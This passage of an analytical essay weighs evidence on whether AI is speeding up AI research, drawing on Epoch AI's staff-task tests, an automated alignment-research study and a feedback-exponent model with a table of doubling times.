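Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work gave more hopeful results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had models do tasks such as planning research projects and graded the results by the standard Epoch applies to people. In October the best models averaged 65%. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82% by November. But none of the six models met the full standard on any task. In the research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss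 the most important findings.

### Where AI researchers beat human ideas

The contrary evidence comes from problems with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic, trying to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

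So AI can sometimes come up with better ideas than people. The agents worked on failures that people had already identified and found ways to measure, and experiments on small models are cheap. An agent can therefore test many ideas and keep the ones that work, even if it can't predict which will. Epoch's task also had a clear score, but each training run was expensive and noisy, so the agents could test fewer ideas and could more easily mistake luck for progress. The cost of a reliable test seems to matter at least as much as whether a task calls for new ideas.

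This is a more specific version of the claim that a system's current intelligence limits how fast it can improve. AI currently speeds up the parts of research that it can test easily, while people still decide what to work on and whether a result means anything. Tadepalli's model, in which the tasks AI can't do limit the pace of research, describes this situation well.

But the same evidence doesn't support the argument that a system of ordinary ability must improve at an ordinary pace. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up while its models were still worse than its researchers at inventing methods and judging ideas, so the models didn't have to match the researchers to make them faster.

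The index behind METR's main figure, which rose 1.9 times as fast, measures well-specified tasks, the kind AI is best at and companies can most easily train for. If judgment, the ability that most limits further research, is improving more slowly, its progress may not have sped up at all.

### Why one doubling of pace can't settle the exponent

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the feedback exponent p in dA/dt = kA^p. A single speedup could have two explanations. If k stayed the same and p is above 1, growth sped up because A rose, and it will continue to speed up. But coding agents also became good enough for everyone at Anthropic to use, and the company hired more people. Those changes may have raised k instead, which could double the pace once, whatever the value of p.

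Suppose capability doubled every 12 months until a one-time rise in k cut the doubling time to 6 months. The table shows how long each doubling takes after that.

| p | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | First two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0 months | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 12.9 months |
| 1 | 6.0 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 months |
| 1.2 | 6.0 months | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 11.2 months |

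In the top row the speedup wears off, and progress is back at its old pace by the sixth doubling, while in the bottom row the pace has doubled again by then. But over the first two doublings, which take about a year, the average pace in the three rows is 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 times the old one. METR had about a year of data and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it couldn't have told these cases apart even with a perfect index.

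The top row is possible because ideas get harder to find. Cotra explains that a company making progress twice as fast also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast. Leaving compute aside, suppose research labor used to double every year, which was just enough to keep progress steady. At twice the pace, it has to quadruple every year. If the number of staff still only doubles, AI has to double each person's productivity every year. A tenfold productivity gain from AI today would have to become twentyfold in a year and fortyfold in two to keep progress from slowing again. Naam could therefore be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, even though AI has already doubled the pace.

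A longer record would quickly separate the cases, because two years after the change, a doubling would take about nine months at p = 0.8 and three months at p = 1.2, a difference even a noisy index should show. Accounting for other changes over that period will be harder. If Anthropic also buys chips and hires faster than before, k rises again, and progress could keep accelerating even with p below 1. Outsiders would then need to know how much compute and labor went into each improvement, along with the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted.
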